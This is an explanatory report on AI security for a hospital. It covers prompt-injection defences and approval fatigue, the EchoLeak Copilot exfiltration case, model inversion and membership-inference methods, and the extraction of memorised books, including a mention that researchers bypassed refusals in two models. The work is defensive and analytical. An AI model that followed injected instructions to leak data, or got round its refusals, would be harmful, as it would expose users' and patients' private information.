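Newer tests show a larger loss in ordinary task performance. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and other defences with five models. Without any defence, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 50.4% of the time, and the model completed 63.2% of its ordinary tasks. With CaMeL or a comparable design, attacks succeeded in at most 6.4% of cases for any model and usually in fewer than 2%. But some models completed fewer than a third of their tasks, while others completed about two-thirds. The privileged model has to write a correct program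 without seeing the data, and weaker models may be bad at this.

CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task, and *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than lightweight defences. This would hardly matter for an assistant that handles a few dozen emails a day.

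The bigger problem is that the design makes the agent less useful. The manager's request was legitimate and Dr Bianchi needed the rota, but the policy blocks it because she isn't on the staff list yet. The design can't handle some requests at all, such as "do whatever the IT department asks in this email", because the privileged model can't read the email and so can't plan the steps. A sponsored SC Media article from 2026 reports that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL.

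Somebody also has to write the policies, and the engineers who build the interpreter can't know, for example, whether a locum may see the rota before she signs her contract. CaMeL checks one action at a time, which makes some rules awkward to express, such as "nobody sends payroll data outside the hospital until the finance director has approved it". Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL to check the whole program against such rules before it runs. If the approval step is missing, the software reports this to the privileged model, which can add it. The check is conservative, so it may block some safe plans.

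### Which permissions an agent may combine

An organisation without CaMeL can still decide what its agents may do. Willison calls it a "lethal trifecta" when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The table shows what happens when the hospital removes one or more of these capabilities from the manager's assistant.

| Assistant's task | Reads outside mail | Opens the shared drive | Sends mail | What a stranger's email could cause |
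|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort and summarise the inbox | Yes | No | No | A false summary, or an urgent message marked as read |
| Answer questions from mail and files | Yes | Yes | No | A false answer, or a leak if the software has another way out |
| Send files to colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Nothing, unless somebody saves the attachment to the drive |
| All of these | Yes | Yes | Yes | The payroll file goes to the attacker |

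Meta's "Rule of Two" turns this into a policy: an agent may have at most two of the three properties in a session, unless a person approves its actions. David C recommends a stricter rule, which he credits to an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger isn't allowed to open the shared drive, so the assistant shouldn't be allowed to either while it reads the stranger's email. The manager could have the assistant summarise her mail in one session and send files in another.

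These are management controls, and they work even against attacks nobody has invented yet. Ordinary software has to enforce them, because telling the model not to open the drive only adds more text to its input. They are also incomplete. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Ariel Fogel, a contributor to OWASP, says the trifecta and the Rule of Two help limit damage, but adds that researchers have shown attacks that need only two of the properties. He also describes attacks that lists of permitted commands made easier, because the agent already had approval for everything the attacker wanted to do.

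The main drawback is that the assistant in the last row is the most useful one. A manager who has to switch sessions 20 times a day will soon ask the IT department for an exception, and the department will often grant it. Such requests should at least go to a risk owner who understands that an exception makes the whole attack possible again.

### EchoLeak

The second row of the table includes "another way out" because of cases like EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could send an employee an email that later caused Copilot to disclose data it could access, without the employee clicking on anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May, and Aim Labs published its findings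 on 11 June. The official record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (Willison, 2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks on a dozen earlier products. In those attacks, the model put private data in the web address of a link, which carried the data to the attacker's server. An assistant that lacks permission to send mail can therefore still pass data to outsiders through a feature that nobody thought of as a way to send it.

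SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited the flaw and customers didn't need to do anything. Customers could have done little about the flaw itself, even with certified management systems, but they could have reduced the possible damage by limiting which files Copilot searched. Many organisations have shared drives that are open to far more people than need them, and an assistant makes that mistake more dangerous because it can search the whole drive in seconds.

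Criminals seem to be taking an interest in prompt injection. SC Media's sponsored article cites a Google study of public web pages that found a 32% increase in malicious injection attempts between November 2025 and February 2026. But the article says that the best-known examples are still researchers' demonstrations, and that no large company has yet suffered a widely known disaster.

### Approval and fatigue

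Instead of removing a permission, the hospital can require the manager to approve each use of it. When the assistant asks for approval to send the payroll file to a stranger, she will refuse if she reads the request.

Suppose an assistant sends 40 messages a day and its user approves each one. At 15 seconds a message, this takes ten minutes a day. If one message in 5,000 results from an attack, the user will see one about every 125 working days. By then the user will have approved thousands of messages without harm, and may well approve the one caused by the attack too.

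Dziemian and colleagues give another reason for doubt. Most agents keep a record of their actions, but these records are too long and complex for people to realistically inspect. The agent's final answer is no substitute, since successful attacks in the competition typically left no sign in it. They didn't measure how often people approve harmful actions, so the size of the problem is uncertain, but approving everything is clearly a weak control.

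The hospital can make approval more useful by requiring it less often. If the manager has to approve only messages that send a file to an address outside the hospital, she might see two requests a day. An attack on the payroll file would then be one request in 250 instead of one in 5,000, and she could spend a full minute on each and still save time. The request should show the real recipient and the name of the file, taken from the mail software and not from the assistant's own description, because an attacker who controls the assistant also controls what it writes.

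An action that is hard to reverse needs approval beforehand. The manager can review the week's filed messages on Friday and move back any that the assistant misplaced, but she can't recall a payroll file once it has been sent. Even if she reads a request carefully, she may approve an attack, for example when the address differs by one letter from that of the hospital's accountants. For payroll data, the hospital could require a second person's approval or keep the file out of the assistant's reach.

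### Whether anyone expects a solution

David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection has been. In December 2025, OpenAI said it was unlikely ever to be completely eliminated and compared it to scams and social engineering, according to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*. OpenAI also advised users to give agents specific instructions instead of broad access (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic took a similar position when attacks succeeded 1% of the time in one test. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes that rate as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem.

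The models have improved a great deal since those statements. But Opus 5's perfect score in the browser test doesn't justify the confidence of The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of everything a browser agent meets, a result of zero successful attacks would be compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of scenarios. Anthropic also ran the test itself and allowed ten attempts per scenario, while a real attacker may make thousands.

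Still, a low success rate changes which uses are reasonable. An attack that works once in 500 attempts is tolerable for an assistant that sorts mail, where the likely damage is a missed message, but not for one that can send out 2,000 people's bank details, where a single success could expose them all. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. The hospital can follow that advice and keep the assistant by leaving payroll to software that doesn't read email.

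## Model inversion and other leaks of training data

Attackers have three main ways to learn about training data from the model itself, without breaking into the archive that holds it.

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Model inversion | A label, or some facts about a person and the model's output for that person | A typical example of the label, or a likely value for a missing fact |
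| Membership inference | A complete record | An estimate of whether the record was in the training data |
| Extraction of memorised text | The opening words of a text | The rest of the text, sometimes word for word |

Only extraction produces a copy of a record. Inverting the label "pneumonia" on the hospital's X-ray classifier would give a blurred composite of thousands of patients, which would harm none of them. But if the hospital also used face recognition to open the pharmacy door, each label in that system would stand for one employee, and model inversion could produce a likeness of that employee.

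### Guessing a patient's genes from a drug dose

*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the term "model inversion". It studied models that recommend a dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too little warfarin can lead to a stroke and too much to uncontrolled bleeding, and one patient may need ten times as much as another. The right dose depends partly on two genes, so the models use a patient's genes as well as age, height, weight and medical history.

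The attacker knows a patient's background and her actual dose, and wants to know which version of a gene called VKORC1 she has. There are three possibilities: A/A, A/G and G/G. The attack tries each of them:

1. Combine the known facts with one version of the gene and run the model.
2. Compare the dose it predicts with the patient's real dose.
3. Multiply the likelihood of a difference that large by the share of patients who have this version.
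4. After trying all three, choose the version with the highest result.

In symbols, the attacker picks the value v that maximises

p(v) × π(y, f(v, k))

where k stands for the known facts, f(v, k) is the predicted dose, y is the real dose, π measures how well the two doses agree given the model's usual errors, and p(v) is the share of patients with version v.

Suppose the agreement scores are 0.40 for A/A, 0.10 for A/G and 0.01 for G/G, and the shares of patients are 20%, 40% and 40%. Multiplying each score by its share gives 0.08, 0.04 and 0.004, so the attacker would guess A/A, with about a 65% chance of being right.

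In the experiments, the attack predicted the gene correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for someone without the model. A model built specifically to predict the gene did only about five percentage points better than the attack.

Most of this gain came from a relationship between genes and dose that holds for everyone who takes the drug, not from the training records of particular patients. The attack was only about four points more accurate for patients in the training data than for other patients, so a patient who had refused to take part in the study would have been almost as exposed as one who had agreed.

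### Rebuilding a face from a name

A year later, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, attacked models that recognised the faces of 40 people. An attacker can't try every possible face, so they used the gradient, as attackers do to make adversarial examples. They started with a blank image and repeatedly changed it to make the model more confident in the chosen name:

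xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + λ∇ₓ f_name(xₜ)

Here f_name is the model's confidence in that name, and λ sets the size of each step.

The researchers paid people to match each recovered image to one of five photographs, or to say that the person wasn't among them. For the simplest model, people answered correctly 75% of the time, and the most skilled workers were right close to 95% of the time. Random guessing would have been right less than 20% of the time. Images from the two more complex models were blurrier, but people still did much better than chance.

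None of the five photographs came from the attacked person's training images, so the experiment shows that the attack recovered a recognisable likeness, but not that it recovered a particular photograph. The models were also very small by current standards. Later attacks use image generators to search only among realistic faces, which gives sharper pictures but may add details that the target model never learned.

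The attack was much faster when the attacker had the model's parameters, taking 1.4 seconds on the simplest model and between 11 and 22 minutes on the other two. Without the parameters, the attacker had to estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time, which took about 20,600 queries per step. The attack still took only about a minute on the simplest model, but would have taken 50 to 80 days on the others.

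Fredrikson and colleagues also attacked a model built from a survey of 553 people, which included a question about whether they had ever cheated on a partner. The model was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a prediction. Its publisher had released the whole tree, including the number of respondents who followed each path. The researchers tested the attack on the 332 respondents whose answers were complete enough. Using the counts, it identified 12 of the 57 who had admitted cheating and wrongly identified nobody. A blackmailer would care more about avoiding wrong identifications than about finding everyone who had cheated. On a larger survey about pornography, the attack again wrongly identified nobody but found only 0.7% of the people who had answered "yes". Without the counts, more than 60% of its identifications were wrong.

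### Testing for membership

Suppose the hospital trains a model only on patients from its tuberculosis clinic. An employer who has a job applicant's chest X-ray from a medical examination might then use membership inference to find out whether she attended the clinic.

The simplest attack is a loss-threshold test. Training reduces the loss on the training scans, so a model tends to be more confident about them than about new ones. For a scan with a known label, a common loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. If p is 99.9%, the loss is about 0.001, and if p is 93%, it is about 0.073. The attacker picks a threshold, such as 0.01, and guesses that any scan with a loss below it was in the training data.

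A classifier may assign 99.9% confidence to an easy scan that was not in its training data, so the test can wrongly flag non-members. Suppose it flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members. If the employer tests 1,000 applicants, ten of whom were in the training data, the test flags six of those ten and 396 other people. A flagged applicant then has only a 1.5% chance of having been a patient at the clinic.

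A better attack accounts for the difficulty of each scan. The attacker trains models on similar data, some with the applicant's scan and some without it, and checks which group the hospital's model resembles more. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) describes a related method, in which the attacker trains a separate model to recognise how a target responds to its own training data. The researchers tested it using only queries to models from commercial services, including Google's.

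False positives make an attack useless in a large population, so a sensible measure is how many members of the training set it finds when it wrongly flags only 0.1% of non-members. Patients with unusual scans are probably at the greatest risk, since a model may have to memorise a rare case to get it right.

### Books that language models have memorised

The usual test for memorised text is to give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it produces the other 50. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) looked for much longer passages. In August and September 2025 they gave four commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked for more.

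Researchers recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, counting only long passages that matched almost word for word. They recovered 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with a direct request, but the researchers had to bypass safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, which refused it.

These are the best results for one very famous book. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered no more than 10% of the text. Cooper and others had earlier extracted whole books from Llama 3.1 70B, whose parameters anyone can download. The four commercial models are now old, so the percentages don't show how much a current model would reveal.

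A language model trained on web text is much less likely to memorise a patient's discharge letter than a famous novel, because the novel probably appears many times in the text, while the letter may appear once or not at all. The risk rises if a hospital fine-tunes a model on its own letters, especially if training repeats the same few thousand letters many times or the archive contains duplicates.

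The attacker would also have to know how a letter begins. Hospital letters often start in the same way, so a name and a date might be enough. Researchers can check their results against the published book, but an attacker who gets a plausible letter about Mrs Novak's kidneys can't easily tell whether it was in the training data.

### Clipping and noise

Differential privacy, which can also limit poisoning, is the main technical defence against these leaks. It requires that a model turn out almost the same whether or not a particular record was in the training data.

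Let M be a training algorithm that uses some randomness, D a set of records, and D′ the same set without one of them. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same is true with D and D′ exchanged. If ε and δ are both 0, the record has no effect at all, and the model can't learn anything from the data. A larger ε lets each record have more influence. δ is a small allowance for rare failures of the e^ε limit, which developers usually set far below one in a million for a large dataset.

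To achieve this, developers change how the model learns from each batch of records:

1. Pick a random batch, giving every record the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss for each record separately. Here the gradient shows how to change the model's parameters, not the image.
3. Clip each gradient g to a maximum length C, by multiplying it by min(1, C / ‖g‖).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total, and divide by the batch size.
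5. Use the result to adjust the parameters.

Suppose C is 1 and a very unusual scan has a gradient of length 40. Clipping reduces its length to 1, so this scan can't change the model more than any other scan could. The noise then makes it hard to tell whether the scan was in the batch.

The noise doesn't grow with the batch, so larger batches reduce its effect. Google used σ of about 0.61 and batches averaging 518,000 examples to train VaultGemma, a language model discussed below. After division by the batch size, the noise in each number was about 0.0000012 times C. With the same σ and batches of 500 scans, the hospital would have about a thousand times as much noise. Its archive is also small, so each scan would be included more often, and the hospital would need a larger σ to reach the same ε. Differential privacy therefore tends to reduce accuracy more for a hospital than for a company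 with billions of documents.

### What a value of epsilon means

The definition limits every membership attack, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Let S be the set of models on which an attack would say "member" for a particular patient. The probability of this when her scan wasn't used is the attack's false-positive rate, and the probability when it was used is the true-positive rate. The definition then becomes

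true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

For an attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members, and ignoring δ, the limits are as follows.

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.16% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 403 | 40% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

For ε = 8 the formula gives 298%, which sets no limit. Exchanging D and D′ in the same definition gives the 99.97%. Raising ε from 2 to 8 increases the permitted risk by far more than a factor of four. At ε = 2 the attack must miss more than 99% of members, while at ε = 8 it could find nearly all of them without violating the guarantee.

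These are upper limits, and real attacks may fall far short of them. A model with an ε of 8 might resist every attack that anyone tries, but the hospital would have to rely on test results, because the proof would guarantee almost no protection.

Even an ε of 2 gives limited protection against an attacker who already suspects that someone's data was used for training. Again ignoring δ, an attack can multiply the odds of membership by at most e^ε. If the employer thought there was a 1% chance that the applicant had attended the clinic, the attack could raise this to at most 6.9%. If the employer started at 50%, it could reach 88%.

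Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about people in general. If patients with a certain gene need less warfarin, an accurate model will reflect this whether or not any one patient took part.

### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, in 2025. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on the model, it was the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its differential privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most about one in nine billion.

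The guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, not a person or even a whole document. Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate sequence. If a short letter appeared twice, ε for the whole letter could be 4, and the limit in the table would rise from 0.74% to 5.5%. If it appeared seven times, ε could be 14, which guarantees almost no protection. For most of its sources, Google used each document fewer than three times.

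Google tested for memorisation with about a million samples, using the standard method of giving the model 50 tokens and checking whether it produced the next 50. It found no exact matches and no approximate ones (continuations that differed from the original by up to 10%). All the ordinary Gemma models had memorised a detectable amount, although newer ones had memorised less.

This is a good result, but a sample can't rule out every leak. Finding no matches in a million passages is compatible with a true rate of up to about three per million. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences, so that rate could still mean about 38,000 memorised passages. The mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence for text that appeared only once, because it doesn't depend on which passages Google tested.

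The private model was much worse at ordinary tasks. The table shows its scores in percent, next to those of a newer ordinary model of the same size and of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easier school science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
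| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Google says private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found a similar loss in factual accuracy. When the models wrote about science, an average of 39.5% of VaultGemma's factual claims were supported, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2.

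Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may have nothing to do with privacy, because Google trained VaultGemma with the data and methods of the older Gemma 2 series. But differential privacy would be expected to lower the score on TriviaQA, since an algorithm that limits the influence of each document will have trouble learning a fact that appears in only a few of them.

A hospital could download an ordinary language model and apply differential privacy only while fine-tuning it on its own letters. This would protect the letters and cost less than training the whole model with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, because it may still reveal text from its original training. The hospital's patients would be at risk only if that text already included their details, but the hospital shouldn't promise that the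 model can't reveal personal data.

### What managers can withhold

Data minimisation means collecting and using only the personal data a task requires. It is the only complete protection against leaks of training records, because a record that was never used can't leak from the model. It is also purely a management decision. The hospital can crop out the patient's name that some scanners print in the corner of the image before training, because the X-ray classifier doesn't need it. If the publisher of the survey model had left out the question about cheating, the model would have held no answers to it.

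The protection covers only the data the hospital actually leaves out. If it removes a letter from the patient's file but a copy remains in the cardiology folder, the model may still learn from the copy. Leaving out records can also harm the people it is meant to protect. A classifier trained without scans from HIV patients may be less accurate for those patients, who are more likely than most people to have unusual lung infections. As the warfarin study showed, a model can also let someone infer facts that are probably true of a patient whose record it never used.

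Retention limits only partly protect training data. If the hospital deletes scans after five years, a thief can't steal them from the archive, but a classifier trained on them keeps whatever it memorised. The hospital would have to retire the classifier too, or retrain it on the remaining scans. Deletion also makes it harder to trace a poisoning attack later, so the hospital has to weigh that risk against the risk of a leak.

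Restricting who may query the model works well for an internal tool, because the radiographers who use it are already allowed to see the scans and have little to gain from an attack. The restriction offers much less protection once the hospital rents the model out.

The hospital could also stop showing confidence scores. Fredrikson and colleagues found that rounding the scores to the nearest 0.05 stopped their query-only attack from producing a recognisable face. But they hadn't tried to adapt the attack to the rounding, and researchers have since developed inversion and membership attacks that need only the label. One membership attack adds more and more noise to a scan until the label changes. Training scans tend to withstand more noise, so the amount needed provides some of the information the score would have given. This may take hundreds of queries per scan, so withholding scores slows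 attacks but doesn't stop them.

Managers should be most careful when deciding whether to release a model's parameters, because they can't reverse a release. Anyone who downloads the model can run as many queries as they like, calculate exact gradients and remove any filter that blocks memorised text. In the face experiments, access to the parameters cut the time an attack took from weeks to minutes. If the hospital wants other researchers to benefit from its classifier, it can keep the parameters on its own server and let the researchers submit scans under a contract.

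### When a model counts as anonymous

These decisions also have legal consequences under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a developer has a strong reason to claim that its model is anonymous. In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the GDPR's application consistent across Europe, whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous.

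According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely, for every person in that data, that somebody could extract their personal data from the model directly or obtain it through queries, even by accident. National authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Models designed to reproduce personal data, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice, do not meet this standard.

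Whether a model counts as anonymous can also depend on who has access to it. The EDPB says that an authority may reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only employees can use, and may expect different levels of testing. The same X-ray classifier could therefore count as anonymous inside the hospital but not after the hospital publishes its parameters.

An authority can also examine how the developer chose its sources, what it removed before training, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and how it limits the model's outputs. None of these is conclusive. The EDPB notes that passing a test against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. If the hospital's documents don't convince the authority that its measures work, the authority may find that the hospital has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The hospital therefore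 needs a record of who tested the model, when, how and with what results.

The opinion relied on 2014 criteria for anonymous data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), published in draft in July 2026, updates them. Data safely counts as anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data or infer something about the person from it. Data that fails any of these tests needs further analysis. Under the draft, the same data can also be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. For example, a hospital may be able to identify the patients in a set of extracts, while an independent research institute that receives them may be unable to. The criteria may still change, as the consultation on the draft was to run until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

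### Who chooses epsilon

The opinion mentions differential privacy as an example of a suitable technique but doesn't say how small ε must be. Engineers can calculate ε for a given amount of noise, but the right limit depends on how much privacy patients are owed, which isn't a technical question. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, calls the choice between differential privacy and other protections "ultimately a business or policy decision" and says that sometimes none of them is enough.

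In March 2025 NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues), which gives advice on judging such protections. It uses the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database. To help buyers examine such promises, it describes a pyramid with ε at the top and the exposure of the collected data at the bottom, and says that buyers need to look at every layer. Even with an ε of 1, the original scans could be on a shared drive that 400 employees can open.

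Buyers also have to ask what unit of data ε protects. Ted's blog on differential privacy lists real uses of the technique with their ε values. One use has an ε of 2.64 for everything one user does in a day, while Google's Environmental Insights Explorer has an ε of 2 for a user's whole week. Simply adding up seven days at 2.64 gives about 18.5 for a week, compared with 2 for the Explorer, even though the two listed values look similar.

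The hospital should usually apply the privacy guarantee to each patient rather than each scan. If ε is 2 for each scan and a patient has had 12 scans, the value for the patient could be as high as 24. The hospital could fix this by using only one scan from each patient, or by clipping the combined gradient of all of a patient's scans. Choosing the unit is harder for text, because a referral letter may describe the patient's daughter as well as the patient, and the daughter may appear in other people's letters too. *How to DP-fy ML* gives this difficulty as one reason why differential privacy doesn't fully match what people expect when their text is used.

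Retraining also weakens the privacy guarantee. If the hospital trains a new classifier on the same patients every quarter with an ε of 2, the combined ε for an attacker who has queried all four versions is up to 8 after a year. The person who approves ε therefore has to know how often the hospital will retrain, and should record ε, δ, the unit and the planned number of versions together.

Sometimes a model is useful only at values of ε too high to protect privacy. Fredrikson and colleagues trained warfarin models with different values of ε and simulated clinical trials of the doses the models recommended. An ε of 1 or less prevented the attack from revealing patients' genes. But with an ε of 5 or less, the risk of death and other serious harm was up to 1.26 times as high as with the usual practice of giving every patient the same starting dose.

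The study used methods from 2014 and only 2,644 training patients, so a larger study with newer methods might find a better balance between privacy and accuracy. A hospital that faced the same results today should reject the private model, because a stroke harms a patient more than someone guessing their gene with 58% accuracy. It could instead use the accurate model and let only the doctors who prescribe warfarin query it. Fredrikson and colleagues similarly conclude that strict access control may be the best answer where privacy and usefulness fundamentally conflict.

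## Evidence on whether process standards reduce attacks and losses

No published study seems to have measured the success rate of attacks, or the number of incidents, before and after organisations adopted ISO/IEC 42001 or another process standard for AI. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 only in 2023, so few organisations have held a certificate for long. Nobody can say how many attacks certification will prevent, so organisations considering it have to rely on reports from those that have adopted the standard and on studies of older schemes for ordinary computer security.

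### Reports from organisations that adopted ISO/IEC 42001

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a method for scoring AI risks, mentions two empirical studies of the standard, one in logistics and one in clinical settings. The studies reported gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust. These gains may be worth the money, but displaying a certificate can win customers' trust without making a company any harder to attack.

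*TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how one company, TVS SCS UK, applied the standard to an assistant built on a language model. The company mapped the new requirements onto management systems it already had, including one for ISO/IEC 27001, and reused its processes for data management and cybersecurity. This saved work, but it would complicate a before-and-after comparison, because the older systems may already have provided much of the benefit. The company also chose metrics for monitoring the assistant. An organisation that recorded how often its assistant followed injected instructions, starting a year before certification, could begin to study whether certification made a difference.

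Certification audits don't show whether process standards reduce attacks and losses, because they don't measure the security of the deployed system. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes adding a separate diagnosis of the system to each line of the audit and applies the method to a past incident involving a Cruise robotaxi. This example shows how the method works, but not whether it prevents incidents. Madhavan and colleagues, who audited the texts of other AI frameworks, acknowledge that nobody has fully tested the assumption that compliance protects systems.

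### Asking certificate holders

Opinion surveys are much more common than counts of attacks. Mirtsch (2021) used a survey of 125 German companies with ISO/IEC 27001 certificates about their motives, the effects they had experienced and the obstacles they met. The survey included no uncertified companies, so it can't show how the certified ones would have fared without a certificate. A manager who persuaded the board to pay for certification also has a reason to think it worked.

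The UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, certifies organisations that use five technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and prompt security updates. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the government and published by its technology ministry, DSIT, surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and, for comparison, 516 organisations that had never held a certificate.

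Of the certificate holders, 91% said the scheme had improved their confidence in being protected, but organisations that had never held a certificate reported similarly high confidence. DSIT suspects that those organisations were overconfident, partly because some holders said in interviews that certification had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about. If so, an organisation's confidence is poor evidence of how well it is protected.

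Holders were also more worried about an attack, rating their concern at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 in the other group. DSIT attributes this to greater awareness. It could also be that organisations with more to lose were more likely to seek a certificate.

The survey question closest to measuring outcomes was whether holders who used the scheme to manage risks from their suppliers had noticed fewer incidents. Only 8% had, while 57% said it was too difficult to gauge. They were probably right, because if certification cut a company's serious attacks from an average of one every ten years to one every 20, nobody at the company could detect the improvement after three years. Researchers therefore have to compare many organisations.

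### How a useless certificate can look effective

Selection bias arises when the organisations that choose to be certified already differ from the others in ways that affect their risk. Suppose 5% of 500 careful companies and 20% of 500 careless ones suffer a breach each year. Certification has no effect on breaches, but 400 of the careful companies are certified and only 100 of the careless ones are.

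| | Careful companies | Careless companies | Breaches in a year | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a certificate | 400 | 100 | 20 + 20 = 40 | 8% |
| Without a certificate | 100 | 400 | 5 + 80 = 85 | 17% |

A researcher who compared the two rows would find that companies with a certificate had less than half the breach rate of the others, and might credit the certificate. Among careful companies, though, the rate would be 5% with or without a certificate. Carefulness is hard to observe, so researchers have to look for cases where something other than carefulness decided who got the certificate.

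The bias can also make certification look harmful. Companies often spend more on security after a breach, which may include getting certified. A researcher who knows that a company had a breach and a certificate in the same three years, but not which came first, might wrongly conclude that certification makes attacks more likely.

### ISO/IEC 27001 and data breaches

PECB, a certification body, published an article headed *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014-2015*. The article cites a figure of almost 24,000 certified companies in 2014, a small share of the world's companies. If 1% of the companies large enough to suffer such a breach were certified, a list of 20 breaches would include no certified companies 82% of the time, even if certification did nothing to prevent breaches. PECB also has a commercial interest in certification.

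In a thesis on the standard, Pandey compared organisations with and without certificates across 40 major breaches from 2014–2015 and 2019–2024. He concluded that access control, operations security and supplier relations were the areas of the standard most relevant to preventing breaches. This may help an organisation decide which controls to check first. But a sample that includes only breached organisations can't show how much a certificate lowers the risk of a breach. If ten of the 40 had certificates, for example, certification may have helped a great deal if half of all comparable organisations were certified, but made no visible difference if only a quarter were. A researcher would also need to count the organisations that weren't breached.

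Toftegaard (2023) studied security itself in *An Effect Analysis of ISO/IEC 27001 Certification on Technical Security of Norwegian Grid Operators*. The operators share an industry and a country, which removes some of the differences that confuse wider comparisons. Gandal, Moore and colleagues describe the results as mixed in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*.

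Investors don't seem to expect much from the certificate either. In *The stock market impact of information security*, Malliouris and Simpson (2019) studied how share prices changed when companies gained certification. According to Gandal and colleagues, ISO/IEC 27001 certification was associated with negative abnormal returns, meaning that the shares did worse than the rest of the market would predict. Investors may have thought the certificate cost more than it was worth, or taken it as a sign of a security problem, but neither belief is evidence of whether certification affects breaches.

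Taken together, these studies are too weak to establish that ISO/IEC 27001 certification prevents breaches, or that it doesn't.

### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

There is more evidence on Cyber Essentials, partly because certification comes with free cyber insurance. *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a 2024 NCSC article by Anne W, reports the insurance provider's figure that organisations with a certificate are 92% less likely to make a claim than those without one. DSIT cites an earlier figure, based on claims from 2022, that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate.

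The minister for cyber security cited the 92% figure at the scheme's tenth-anniversary event and said the government could now prove that the scheme improves security. A later government press release repeated the figure with the words "proving it works".

The gap in claims doesn't prove that certification reduces them, but selection bias would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap. In the example above, careless companies were four times as likely as careful ones to suffer a breach. Even if every careful company had a certificate and no careless one did, selection could make the certificate look at most 75% effective. For selection alone to produce an 80% gap, organisations without certificates would have to be five times as likely to claim for reasons other than lacking one. A 92% gap would require them to be 12.5 times as likely.

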